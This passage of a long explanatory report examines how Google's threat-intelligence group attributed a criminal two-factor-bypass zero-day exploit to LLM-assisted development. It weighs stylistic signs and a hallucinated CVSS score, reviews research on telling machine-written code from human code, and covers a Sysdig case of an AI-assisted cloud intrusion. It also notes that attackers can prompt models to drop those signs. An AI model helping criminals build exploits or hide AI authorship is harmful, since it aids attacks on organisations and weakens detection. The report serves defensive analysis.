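# How Google attributed a criminal zero-day exploit to AI-assisted development

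## The exploit and what Google disclosed about it

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the unit at Google that tracks hackers, reported that criminals had prepared an attack with a zero-day exploit. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to make it misbehave. This flaw was a zero-day vulnerability, meaning that the software's maker did not know about it and so had not fixed it. GTIG concluded that a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text and code to write both, had helped the criminals find the flaw and turn it into an attack. According to *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), this was the first zero-day exploit GTIG had come across that it believed someone had developed with AI.

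People in computer security had expected something like this for years. In late 2024 Google's AI agent, Big Sleep, found a zero-day. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, regards that as the real turning point because it proved that a machine could find one. "We finally uncovered some evidence this is happening," he said of the criminal case in CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, adding that several other AI-developed zero-days were probably already in play. That evidence came in May, and the part Google published fits into one paragraph.

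### The planned attack

GTIG's report covers subjects from state-backed hackers in China and North Korea to malware that queries an AI model while it runs. In three paragraphs on the criminal case, GTIG describes prominent criminals who had joined forces to plan a "mass vulnerability exploitation operation", meaning an attack on many users of the same software at once. Their exploit was a script in the programming language Python that bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to a password.

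The exploit targeted a popular web-based tool for administering computer systems. Businesses use such tools to run servers, websites and applications remotely and to control what each employee's account can do, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hackers used AI to build zero-day attack, Google researchers say*. An intruder who gets into one is well placed to reach many other systems. The tool was also open-source, so anyone, including the criminals, could read its code.

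The script worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. It let them bypass two-factor authentication, which is meant to stop an attacker who has only a stolen password. To attack on a large scale, the criminals would presumably also have needed many stolen passwords, but GTIG does not discuss that.

In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, Hultquist gave a reason for using a secret flaw in one quick campaign. Extortionists have to tell their victims about the break-in to get paid, and the flaw will not stay secret for long after that, so their best option is to use it fast. Government spies, who want to stay unnoticed, can go more slowly. The group in this case already knew the method, since Hultquist told CyberScoop that it had a "strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation".

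GTIG told the tool's maker, which fixed the flaw. It is unclear how close the criminals had come to an attack by then. O'Brien's Associated Press story *‘It’s here’* (2026) reports that Google also notified law enforcement and disrupted the operation before it caused any damage. In GTIG's report and in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google claims only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that errors in the criminals' implementation likely interfered with successful use, but it does not explain what the errors were, and GTIG's report does not mention them.

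So it is unclear whether anyone ever ran the script against a real victim. If nobody did, the May flaw might not count as a zero-day under the definition Google Threat Intelligence Group used in its review of zero-days from 2025, which required that somebody had maliciously exploited the flaw in the wild before a patch was public. It is still a zero-day in the looser and more common sense of a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

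The flaw was a logic error, which GTIG describes as a hardcoded trust assumption. A developer had written a rule into the program that something could be trusted without a check, which contradicted the program's own requirement for a second authentication factor. Code like this runs without crashing, and crashes are one of the main things that automated bug-hunting tools look for. GTIG thinks that LLMs are good at noticing such contradictions, and this seems to be part of its case that an LLM found the flaw.

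### What Google published as evidence

GTIG gives its reasons in a two-sentence paragraph. It first concludes with "high confidence" that the exploit was developed with AI assistance, based on the "structure and content of these exploits". It then gives examples from the script: explanatory text like that in programming tutorials, a severity score that the AI model had apparently made up, and tidy textbook formatting with detailed help menus.

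GTIG may have had more evidence than it published. It writes "exploits", in the plural, while all of its examples come from one script, and it introduces them with "for example", so the list is presumably incomplete. Hultquist told Dustin Volz of The New York Times that Google had other indicators that AI wrote the code, but he declined to discuss them, according to traeai's *Google Says Criminal Hackers Used A.I. to Find a Major Software Flaw*, a repost of Volz's article. It is hard to give those indicators any weight without knowing what they are.

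The caption of the figure accompanying the paragraph, "Cyber crime threat actors leveraged AI to identify and exploit zero-day vulnerability", restates GTIG's conclusion. A second figure compares the general ability of LLMs to find flaws with that of other methods. GTIG also lists the case in an appendix that sorts the report's activity by MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. There, GTIG repeats that AI helped to identify the flaw and develop the exploit, but gives no further reasons.

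At least one person outside Google, former US National Security Agency cybersecurity director Rob Joyce, looked at the findings before they came out. He told Volz that "A.I.-authored code does not announce itself" but found Google's clues compelling, calling them "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene". Given his background, his endorsement adds some support to Google's conclusion. How much depends on whether he read the script itself or only Google's description of it, and the article on traeai doesn't specify which.

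The news coverage adds less evidence than its volume suggests, because reporters worked from GTIG's text and from conversations with Google's staff. GTIG shared the text with several outlets, including The Hacker News, which published *Hackers Used AI to Develop First Known Zero-Day 2FA Bypass* (2026). The outlets that report an invented severity score in the script are all repeating one observation by one team.

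### What Google withheld

Google withheld six things that an outside analyst would want. The table lists each one, what little Google did say about it, and the check that disclosing it would allow.

| Withheld | What Google did say | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The full script | A few examples of its features, and one figure | Count the supposed signs of AI, and look for passages that do not fit |
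| The tool and the exact flaw | A popular open-source, web-based administration tool, now fixed | Test how easily a person, or an LLM, finds the flaw in the tool's code |
| The criminal group | Prominent; no evidence of a tie to an adversarial government, O'Brien reported | Compare the script with code that the group wrote earlier |
| The date of the discovery | "Recent", according to The Spokesman-Review; within the past few months, according to traeai | Work out which AI models the criminals could have used |
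| The AI model | Most likely neither Google's Gemini nor Claude Mythos, from the AI company Anthropic, O'Brien reported | Have the same model write similar scripts, and compare them |
| How GTIG came upon the exploit | Nothing, according to CyberScoop | Judge whether other traces of AI use, such as saved prompts, lay alongside it |

The most serious omission is the script. GTIG did not even publish its hash, a short string of characters that identifies a file and would let other security companies search their own collections for a copy.

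Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Anyone who obtained the full script could attack every unpatched copy of the tool, or would have a starting point for such an attack if the script really contained errors. GTIG researchers have since suggested, in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), that attackers may be using LLMs to study patches, announcements and published sample exploits so they can build attacks on known flaws more quickly. Naming the group could spoil a police investigation, and explaining how GTIG found the exploit could expose a source. The silence about the AI model is more puzzling. Perhaps Google does not know which model it was, since ruling out two candidates is much easier than identifying the right one.

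Little more about the May case seems to have come out since. GTIG returned to the subject of AI and hacking at least three times later in 2026. Its September tracker, covered in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), dealt largely with AI agents that steal passwords and other credentials. The study of vulnerability data in which GTIG made its remark about patches followed at the end of that month. In November, as Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reported, GTIG described an operation in which an AI system compared old and new versions of web applications, drafted exploits and ran them with no person involved. None of the three articles names the tool, the group or the model from May, and all three still appeared to be secret as of early December 2026.

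Public records of software flaws don't help much either. The maker's fix may well have an entry in CVE, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities, but the list is long. New entries rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, Help Net Security reported from GTIG's study. The entries also have no standard tag for flaws that AI discovered. A search for two-factor bypasses in administration tools could turn up a plausible candidate, but confirming it would require the script or a statement from Google.

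### Three separate questions

In this report, "attribution" means tracing a piece of code to AI. This is narrower than its usual meaning in computer security, which is working out which people or government carried out an attack. Google has largely kept its views on that to itself.

Outsiders cannot repeat that attribution, because it depends on the style of the whole script and they have only Google's examples. They can't tell whether the explanatory text runs through the entire file or appears in a few places, or whether some parts look human-written. They can still examine the method. Researchers have measured how well people and software distinguish machine-written code from human code, and investigators of some other attacks had much more evidence than the code's style.

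GTIG makes two claims when it writes that AI supported the "discovery and weaponization" of the flaw. One is that an AI model wrote the script, or much of it, and every sign that GTIG lists bears on this claim. The other is that an AI model found the flaw, and the signs give almost no evidence about that. A skilled person could find a flaw by hand and then have a chatbot write the script, and the comments and help menus would look the same. A model could also find the flaw and a person could write the code.

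Press accounts differed on what Google knew about AI's role in finding the vulnerability. O'Brien wrote that Google had found evidence that the hackers used an LLM to discover it. CyberScoop reported that GTIG was fairly confident of meaningful AI use throughout the process but had not yet determined whether AI had discovered the flaw. Both accounts drew on the same report and quoted the same chief analyst.

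Whether AI helped write the exploit and whether it helped find the vulnerability are separate questions, and the degree of certainty may differ between them. Google assigned the "high confidence" rating to its own judgment, which it based partly on evidence that nobody else can see.

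## Tutorial-style comments, help menus and tidy formatting as signs

Apart from the invented severity score, GTIG named four stylistic features of the script: "an abundance of educational docstrings", "detailed help menus", a "textbook Pythonic format" and a "clean _C ANSI color class". GTIG didn't explain these terms, presumably because it was writing for people who work with code.

### What the four features are

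A docstring is text between triple quotation marks in a Python program that explains what the program or one of its parts does. Like a comment, which is a note after a # sign, it is for human readers and doesn't change what the program does. Most docstrings are short and practical. An educational one also teaches, for example by telling a reader who has never seen such a program why a step is necessary.

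A help menu lists the settings a user can change, and appears when someone runs a program with the option `--help`. Python's built-in argparse module generates the menu automatically, but the programmer still has to write the description of each setting, and many don't bother for a script that only they will run.

Programmers call code "Pythonic" when it follows what experienced Python users consider good style. For example, a Pythonic programmer prints every name in a list by writing `for name in names`, while a newcomer from another language might count through the positions and look up each name by its number. Python also has an official style guide, PEP 8, which covers things like spacing and capital letters. GTIG seems to use "textbook" to mean that the script follows such rules throughout, as code in a textbook does but working code often doesn't.

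Scripts like this one usually run in a terminal, a window that shows only text. To turn text red, a program prints a short code in front of it, following a standard named after the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The code for bright red is `\033[91m`, and `\033[0m` switches back to normal. These codes are awkward to type, so programmers often name them and group the names in a class, a labeled container for related code. With the color class `_C`, the programmer can write `_C.RED` instead. The C presumably stands for color, and the underscore is a Python convention for something that only the program itself should use.

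### One script in two styles

Here is a ten-line script that checks how full a disk is and prints a warning above 90%. A person in a hurry might write it like this:

```python
import shutil, sys

p = sys.argv[1] if len(sys.argv) > 1 else "/"
lim = 90
t, u, f = shutil.disk_usage(p)
pct = u / t * 100
print(p, round(pct), "%")
if pct > lim:
    print("low space")
    sys.exit(1)
```

It works, but a stranger would have to puzzle out that `p` is the place to check and `lim` is the limit. The script never uses `f`, the free space. An LLM that got a plain request for the same thing would be more likely to produce something like this:

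```python
"""
Disk Space Checker

Reports how full a disk is and warns the user above a set limit.

Usage:
    python3 disk_check.py --path / --limit 90
"""

import argparse
import shutil
import sys

class _C:
    """ANSI color codes for terminal output."""
    RED = "\033[91m"
    GREEN = "\033[92m"
    RESET = "\033[0m"

def get_usage_percent(path: str) -> float:
    """
    Calculate how full a disk is.

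    A full disk can stop programs from saving data, so it is
    good practice to check disk usage regularly.

    Args:
        path: Any folder on the disk.

    Returns:
        The percentage of the disk in use.
    """
    usage = shutil.disk_usage(path)
    return usage.used / usage.total * 100

def main() -> None:
    """Read the options, check the disk and print the result."""
    parser = argparse.ArgumentParser(description="Check how full a disk is.")
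    parser.add_argument("--path", default="/",
                        help="folder on the disk to check")
    parser.add_argument("--limit", type=float, default=90,
                        help="warn when usage passes this percentage")
    args = parser.parse_args()

    percent = get_usage_percent(args.path)
    if percent > args.limit:
        print(f"{_C.RED}[!] Low space: {percent:.0f}% full{_C.RESET}")
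        sys.exit(1)
    print(f"{_C.GREEN}[+] OK: {percent:.0f}% full{_C.RESET}")

if __name__ == "__main__":
    main()
```

The second script does the same job in more than five times as many lines. The docstring at the top introduces the program and shows how to run it. The one inside `get_usage_percent` is educational, because it explains why a full disk is a problem, which anybody checking a disk already knows. The `help=` entries supply the text of the help menu, and `_C` holds the colors. The whole file follows the textbook format, with whole words as names, one import per line, two blank lines between parts, and notes on the types of inputs and outputs (`path: str` means the path is text).

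### Why LLMs write this way

An LLM learns to code by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of existing code, so its style starts from that code. Developers often choose the code for how well it teaches. For *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), researchers started with over 35 million public Python files and samples. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 of them by educational value for a beginner, then trained a simple classifier on those ratings to judge other files. Developers were still filtering this way in 2026. For the small model in *IMU-1* (2026), they kept only the Python files that scored above 3.75 out of 5 for educational quality, and above 4.1 in a later stage. General-purpose filters can also favor code that explains itself. In *QuRating* (2024), two of four automatic quality ratings for training text favored code with comments and documentation, although they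 weren't designed for code.

Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, went a step further and had an LLM rewrite the training data. They took public Python code, threw out files with errors or poor style, and told the LLM to bring the rest into line with Google's Python style guide. The LLM added docstrings and notes on types, and tidied up the names. A second pass turned trivial snippets into instructive examples. Training on the results of the first pass raised a model's score on HumanEval, a standard test of writing short Python functions, by 7 to 9 points, and the second pass added another 5 or 6. So developers have a reason to feed their models tidy, well-explained code even if they don't care how the output looks. (Fujii and colleagues also marked down files with overly long comments, so they weren't after explanation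 at any price.)

Developers then train the model further by rewarding the answers they like. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), some of these rewards come from models of human preference that cover readability and idiomatic style. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) used an automatic measure of code quality as a reward and got better-quality code than without that reward.

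A developer who uses AI judges during training could also end up with a model that explains more than its users want. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, compared the choices of 13 AI judges with those of people. For code written in a chat, the judges preferred longer explanations, while people preferred shorter ones. When the task was to edit existing code, however, the judges tended to give clarity less weight than people did. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), superficial additions led some AI judges to accept wrong code.

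Finally, comments can help the model write code. What an LLM has already written affects what it writes next, so a comment can serve as a small plan. In *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), suppressing comments lowered the success rate of some models by up to 14.5% but raised it for others. Across 88 models, how much a model commented had no clear relation to how often its code worked.

We can only guess how far any of this applies to the criminals' still unnamed model, because the leading developers mostly don't disclose their training data.

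### What researchers have measured

The measured differences between human and machine code are real, but they don't match the stereotype very neatly.

In *Between Lines of Code*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 Python functions from open-source projects, gave the LLM CodeLlama the opening line and description of each, and had it write the rest. They then measured how predictable the human and machine code was to a language model. The machine's code was more predictable overall. The gap was nearly twice as wide for spacing and for comments as for the code as a whole, but only about half as wide for the names used in the code. This supports GTIG's point about format, because LLMs lay out code more regularly than people usually do by hand.

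The same experiment offers less support for the idea that LLMs explain everything. CodeLlama's functions were shorter than the human ones, and they had many more comments only when the researchers increased the randomness of its output. CodeLlama is also small and old by current standards. A later comparison, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), also found that LLMs wrote shorter Python functions. Human functions averaged 142 tokens (words, symbols and the like), against 59 for the most concise LLM, though the LLMs' function names were as long as the human ones or slightly longer.

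*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) grouped code by statistical similarity and found that human code fell into one group and code from all the LLMs into another, in every programming language tested. This suggests that LLMs share a coding style, and that an analyst can notice it without knowing which model wrote a script.

The contrast is fainter in code from real projects. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, matched nearly 37,000 functions and similar pieces of code that AI had probably written, plus about 7,500 whole files, with older human code from the same projects. The two kinds differed very little on most of the 77 measures, perhaps because programmers edit an LLM's code until it fits in. Comments were an exception, making up a higher share of the AI files. But the researchers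 found the AI code by searching for comments like "generated by ChatGPT", so their sample probably leans toward programmers who leave comments in place. It also helps GTIG that a one-off exploit doesn't have to fit into an existing project, so there is less reason to edit the LLM's style away.

None of these studies counted help menus or color classes. *Code2Doc* (2025) comes closest on docstrings, with a set of rules meant to keep AI-written documentation out of a dataset. The rules flag stock phrases, very uniform formatting, and docstrings that contain nearly every standard section, from parameters to examples. The last rule would make the second script above look suspicious. However, these are rules of thumb, and the signs on GTIG's list appear to be too.

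### The argument from style

GTIG doesn't spell out how it gets from these features to an AI model, but the argument seems to be:

1. LLMs usually write code with these features.
2. Criminals who write code for their own use seldom do.
3. So an LLM probably wrote this criminal script.

AI models tend to write tutorial-style comments when given a plain request, but they usually leave them out if the user asks. *MultiAIGCD* (2025) instructed models to omit comments, and most of the resulting code had none. An analyst can therefore infer very little about who wrote a script from its lack of comments, and criminals who read GTIG's report will know to ask for code without these signs.

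Oddly, GTIG describes the format as "highly characteristic of LLMs training data" rather than of LLM output. People wrote most of that data, so the phrase, taken literally, means that many human programmers write like this too. The argument would then depend mostly on the second premise.

There is some evidence that malware tends to have fewer comments than other software. In *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers*, Vouvoutsis, Patsakis and Casino (2026) compared leaked malware with ordinary open-source software. The median comment density was 0.13 for the malware, 0.26 for popular Python packages and 0.29 for open security tools. They suggest that attackers leave out explanations to avoid helping investigators, or rivals who might copy the code.

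*The MalSource Dataset* (Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero, 2018) is usually cited as evidence for the opposing view. It compared 456 pieces of malware from 1975 to 2016 with nine well-known open-source programs and reported no noticeable difference in commenting. Yet its own figures show a median of 10.7 comment lines per 100 lines of code in the malware and 23.4 in the nine programs, roughly the same two-to-one gap that Vouvoutsis and colleagues found.

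A two-to-one gap between medians still leaves a lot of overlap. One remote-control program in the older collection had more lines of comment than of code. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gathered 6,032 pieces of malware from the code-sharing site GitHub and report in *MASCOT* an average comment ratio of about 18%, much the same as in the older collection. All three teams counted comments of any kind, mostly in malware written in languages other than Python. The premise concerns educational docstrings in private criminal exploits, and nobody seems to have counted those.

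Even if both premises are true, the conclusion depends on how common AI-written scripts already were among such criminals. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI was writing about 30% of new Python functions by American programmers on GitHub at the end of 2024, so AI-written scripts were probably not rare among these criminals by 2026.

### Who else writes like this

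Security researchers are the most obvious exception to the second premise. They publish exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and they want strangers to understand and run them. A docstring about the flaw, a help menu and colored status messages are normal in such code. The May flaw was still secret, so the criminals can't have copied a published exploit for it, but they could have adapted one for a different flaw or worked with someone who had picked up a researcher's habits.

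Criminals also write software for other people. Kotov and Massacci studied the source code of 30 commercial exploit kits, packages of ready-made attacks for sale. According to a summary of that study by Vouvoutsis and colleagues, the kits' makers followed the same basic routines as ordinary programmers but had lower security standards. Customers and partners both need a help menu. The criminals in the May case had joined forces, so whoever wrote the script probably wasn't writing only for personal use. This explains the help menu better than it explains the docstrings, because a partner needs to know which options to set but probably doesn't need a tutorial.

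A help menu or color class may also have been copied from older code. Calleja and colleagues found 984 stretches of shared code, averaging 112 lines, among 115 malware projects in C and C++. A Python programmer can just as easily keep a template with a help menu and a color class, and start every new script from it. Python programmers were sharing small color classes long before LLMs could write code.

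An even simpler innocent explanation for the tidy layout is that the programmer used a formatter. Formatters are free programs, such as Black, that rearrange the spacing and line breaks of a Python file in a second or so, and many programmers run one every time they save. Shi and colleagues found that human and machine code differed most in spacing, and a formatter can remove most of that difference without any AI, although it won't write docstrings or a help menu.

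These signs are hardest to interpret when a person wrote the exploit and an LLM cleaned it up, which takes a single request. *Recall Before Rerank* (2026), a study of how to search for similar code, had a small LLM rewrite existing programs, "adding only explanatory comments and using a cleaner programming style". A criminal who did the same before passing a script to partners could end up with docstrings, tidy formatting and quite possibly the other signs. An analyst could then correctly conclude that an LLM had worked on the file, but not that it had built the exploit. Earlier drafts or saved prompts could show whether the LLM built the exploit or only cleaned it up, but style can't, because it mostly reflects whoever edited the text last.

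### Which signs carry weight

The educational docstrings are the best of the four signs. They take effort to write, do nothing for the attack, and explain the exploit to anyone who obtains the file. Neither a formatter nor a template could have supplied text about a flaw that nobody else knew of. The quantity also matters, because one long docstring at the top of an exploit is ordinary, but a tutorial-style explanation in every small function would be strange in a private tool. GTIG writes of "an abundance" but gives no count.

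The help menu is weak evidence, since anyone who expects other people to run a script has a reason to write one. The textbook format is weaker still, because automatic formatters can produce it. The color class would normally be weak evidence too, but its name, `_C`, would be a useful clue if one or two LLMs used it habitually and people hardly ever did. Google is well placed to check this by having various models write similar scripts, but it hasn't published any such comparison.

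The four signs are largely one piece of evidence for AI rather than four. They tend to appear together because the same habit of finishing and explaining everything produces all of them. An LLM has that habit by default, and a careful human programmer may have it too. Once an analyst has seen a script full of docstrings, a detailed help menu is not much of a surprise whichever of the two wrote it, so it adds little to the case for AI.

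## The invented severity score

The remaining item on GTIG's list is a factual claim rather than a matter of style. GTIG lists "a hallucinated CVSS score" among the script's docstrings. A CVSS score is a number from 0 to 10 that rates how severe a software flaw is. A hallucination is a specific statement by an AI model that looks factual but has no basis. Calling the score hallucinated therefore assumes that an AI model wrote it, which is what the score is supposed to help prove. GTIG could directly observe only that the script contained a score with no apparent source.

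### How a score comes about

FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and lets anyone use it. Official scores usually come from CVE Numbering Authorities, the organizations that register flaws in the CVE list. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) explains that these organizations come from government, industry and academia. The US standards agency, NIST, used to add its own score to every entry in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Since 15 April 2026, it no longer routinely does so when the numbering authority has already supplied one (NIST, 2026).

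CVE covers only publicly known flaws, according to MITRE's *A Look at the CVE and CVSS Relationship* (2018). A flaw unknown to the software's maker normally has no CVE entry and no published score.

To score a flaw, an analyst makes eight choices about it and writes them as a string of letters called a vector. The table below breaks down an example vector, since Google hasn't published one for the May flaw. The example describes a flaw that an attacker can use remotely but only after logging in. The vector begins `AV:N/AC:L/PR:L` and continues in the order of the rows. Each choice except scope has a numerical weight. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the weights and the meanings of the choices.

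| Choice | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AV:N | Attack vector: network, so the attack works remotely | 0.85 |
| AC:L | Attack complexity: low, so it needs no special preparation | 0.77 |
| PR:L | Privileges required: low, meaning an ordinary user's account | 0.62 |
| UI:N | User interaction: none, so nobody has to click on anything | 0.85 |
| S:U | Scope: unchanged, so the damage stays within the flawed program's own area of authority | Selects the formula |
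| C:H | Confidentiality: total loss | 0.56 |
| I:H | Integrity: total loss | 0.56 |
| A:H | Availability: total loss | 0.56 |

The formula in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* turns the last three weights into an impact score and the first four into an exploitability score, then adds the two:

```
Impact         = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)) = 5.87
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84
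Total          = 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8
```

If the attacker doesn't need an account, "privileges required" changes to none and its weight rises from 0.62 to 0.85. Exploitability becomes 3.89 and the total becomes 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. That one change moves the flaw from "high" to "critical", which starts at 9.0.

Mathematicians got the formula's odd constants by fitting it to experts' ratings of real flaws. With a free online calculator, the criminals could have scored their own flaw in a minute. The result would have been a valid CVSS score even though no authority had issued it, so a number alone doesn't prove fabrication.

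### What "hallucinated" could mean

GTIG may have meant that the script presented the score as official, that the score didn't fit the flaw, or that it came with an identifier that doesn't exist. Some of these would be much better evidence of AI than others, but neither GTIG's text nor its figure caption makes clear which one it meant, and Google doesn't seem to have explained it since.

If the docstring gave the NVD as the source of the score, that would be false whatever the number was, because the NVD couldn't have scored a flaw that nobody had reported. Daily Security Review's *Google GTIG Documents First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* (2026) leans toward this reading, describing a score "that no standards body had assigned". But that description would also fit a score that one of the criminals had worked out with a calculator. The score would be a false claim of this kind only if the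 script attributed it to an official source.

It is harder to show that a score doesn't fit the flaw. The May flaw was useful only to somebody with a valid username and password, so a score of 9.8, which assumes that no account is needed, looks like a mistake. But an analyst could argue that a person who hasn't passed the second check hasn't logged in yet. Official scorers disagree about this choice. For one flaw from 2024, the numbering authority HiddenLayer, a security company, chose "low" and NIST chose "none", according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025). The impact is debatable too. If the stolen account gave limited access to data and no way to shut anything down, the illustrative score would drop from 8.8 to 5.4. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite an experiment in which 68% of participants changed their ratings when they scored the same flaws again.

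The case for an LLM would be firmer if the script contained both a score and a vector, and the two didn't match. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Dixit, Dong and Li (2026) recalculated the NVD's scores for 86,870 flaws from their vectors and found no mismatches. When they asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small LLM, for both, its score matched its own vector in only 3.4% of cases. Extra training on NVD entries raised that to 99.8%. A mismatch would therefore suggest an LLM, or a person who didn't use a CVSS calculator, but a match wouldn't rule out an LLM.

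A made-up CVE number would be the best evidence. Anyone with the script could look the number up and find either nothing or an unrelated flaw. The criminals presumably knew their flaw was secret, so they had no reason to think it had a number.

### How LLMs come to invent such details

Published exploits and security advisories often begin with a block of facts, such as the affected product, the CVE number and the severity. An LLM that has learned from many of these may start a new exploit the same way:

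```
Title:     Two-factor bypass in ExamplePanel
Severity:  CVSS
```

The model now has to continue the second line. In its training text, a number nearly always comes next, and rarely a note that the flaw hasn't been scored, so the model can write "9.8" without calculating anything. If an LLM wrote the May script, this is probably how the score got there, although the criminals may have asked for a severity rating. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) similarly divides hallucinated software packages into "induced" ones, where the user asks for something that doesn't exist, and "natural" ones, which the model introduces without being asked.

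An LLM that guesses is likely to guess high. Mell and colleagues counted the vectors of 73,446 flaws in the NVD in January 2021 and found that the most common, at about 14%, was the vector that gives a score of 9.8. Dixit and colleagues found that their trained model scored 20.0% of flaws from 2024 at 9.8, when the correct share was 10.5%. When a description lacked detail, the model tended to give the usual score for that type of flaw. Without the extra training, it rated 62.4% of a sample critical, compared with 13.3% in the NVD.

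*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) found that larger models also overestimate severity. Eight LLMs scored 240 real vulnerability reports, and at best, a model gave 49.58% of them the right severity level. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.17%. Whatever the prompt, every model overestimated the severity of at least 45% of the reports.

Feng and colleagues also found two models inventing the grounds for a score. For a vector that scores 10.0, both DeepSeek-R1 and LLaMA-3.1-405B answered 9.8. DeepSeek-R1 relied on a value supposedly recalled from an "official calculator", while LLaMA made up a numerical weight for scope. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and a current one may well do better, especially if it can run a calculator. In Jafarikhah and colleagues' larger test of more than 31,000 flaws, GPT-5 was the most accurate of six models on "privileges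 required" but got only 71.6% right. The models often confused "low" with "none", the two values HiddenLayer and NIST disagreed on.

These studies measure wrong scores, which people also produce. Invented package names are a cleaner test, because a package either exists or it doesn't. Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name from public registries, and LLMs sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published. Spracklen and colleagues measured how often this happens in a 2025 USENIX Security study, using 576,000 code samples from 16 LLMs. *PackMonitor* (2026) summarizes the study and reports that 19.7% of the packages the models recommended didn't exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones, and the models invented 205,474 different names.

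*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five newer models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned were invented. Fabrication persists, but most package names in AI-written code are real, so the absence of an invented detail is weak evidence of who wrote a script. A fake name can also be a clue to which model wrote the code, since 81% of the fake names that Spracklen and colleagues collected each came from only one of the 16 models they tested. A CVSS score is a much weaker clue, because there are only 101 possible values and a few of them are very common.

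Churilov's work also shows how easy it is to mistake something real for a hallucination. An earlier version of the paper listed 127 names that all five models had supposedly invented, but 26 were correct code, because the name a Python program uses for a package can differ from the name in the registry. After a check against the live registries, the list shrank to 104. GTIG worked with the maker of the affected tool, so it was well placed to make an equivalent check on the score, but it doesn't describe one.

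### Invented references in a cloud intrusion

The security company Sysdig had published a similar argument three months before Google and showed much more of the evidence. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack on 28 November 2025 against an organization that used AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The intruder got in with credentials that the victim had left in public storage, then replaced the code of an existing program to create keys for an administrator's account.

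The intruder next tried to enter other AWS accounts in the same organization. Three of the account numbers on the list didn't belong to the organization. Two were 123456789012 and 210987654321, and the third may have been a real account belonging to an outsider. The intruder also stored a script for setting up a powerful machine to train AI models. The script tried to download the training code from a nonexistent GitHub repository under the name "anthropic". Brucato and Clark took the account numbers and the repository as signs that an LLM was involved.

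The account numbers are the weaker sign. The two with digits in order look like sample numbers from a tutorial, and a person who copied an example without editing it would have tried them too. The fake repository is harder to explain that way. A comment above the download command includes the words "if exists", and the script continues if the download fails, so its author allowed for the repository being missing. But the last command starts a training program from the downloaded folder, so the script couldn't do its main job without the repository. A person who meant to use the script would probably have checked that the repository existed.

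Brucato and Clark had other reasons to suspect an LLM was involved. The intruder's code had comments in Serbian and thorough error handling, and it was running within eight minutes of the credential theft. One login session was named "claude-session", but the name may refer to the Claude models the intruder ran using the victim's account rather than to how the code was written.

Outsiders can assess each of these clues because Sysdig published the account numbers and the relevant code, but Google has not published comparable evidence for the score. Brucato and Clark expect hallucinations like these to become rarer as AI agents get more accurate, so even a strong clue of this kind may not stay useful for long.

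### Could a person have made it up?

The invented score adds evidence of AI assistance that the tidy style doesn't. A careful human programmer may well write docstrings, a help menu and neat code, but would be less likely to invent a score. The two clues aren't completely independent, since an LLM that writes long docstrings has more chances to make something up. But a code formatter can't invent a score, and the score did nothing to help the attack.

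A person could still have estimated the score. One of the criminals may simply have thought of the flaw as "a 9.8", or may have exaggerated to impress the others. Researchers who report flaws for money have a similar reason to exaggerate, because, as Feng and colleagues point out, they usually earn more when the severity is higher. This explanation is hard to dismiss if the script contained only a number, even one that was too high, but it is much less convincing if the script named an official source or a CVE number.

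The score could also have been left over from an older script that the programmer reused as a template, in which case it would be a real score for a different flaw. An old CVE number next to it would reveal this, and GTIG would then presumably not have called the score hallucinated. Without such a number, a leftover score would look the same as an invented one.

Deliberate planting seems the least likely explanation. It would have taken only one line of text, and attackers could already have read in Sysdig's February report that analysts treat invented references as a sign of AI. But it's hard to see what the criminals would have gained. Making the script look machine-written wouldn't hide who used it, and they were planning a quick campaign for profit, not trying to confuse investigators. Now that Google has publicized the sign, criminals have more reason to delete such a score than to add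 one.

Google could clear up most of this by publishing the line that contains the score, with the tool's name removed. The line would show whether the script contained a bare number or a false claim that anyone could check, and it seems unlikely to help anyone attack the tool.

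## How well machine-written code can be told from human code

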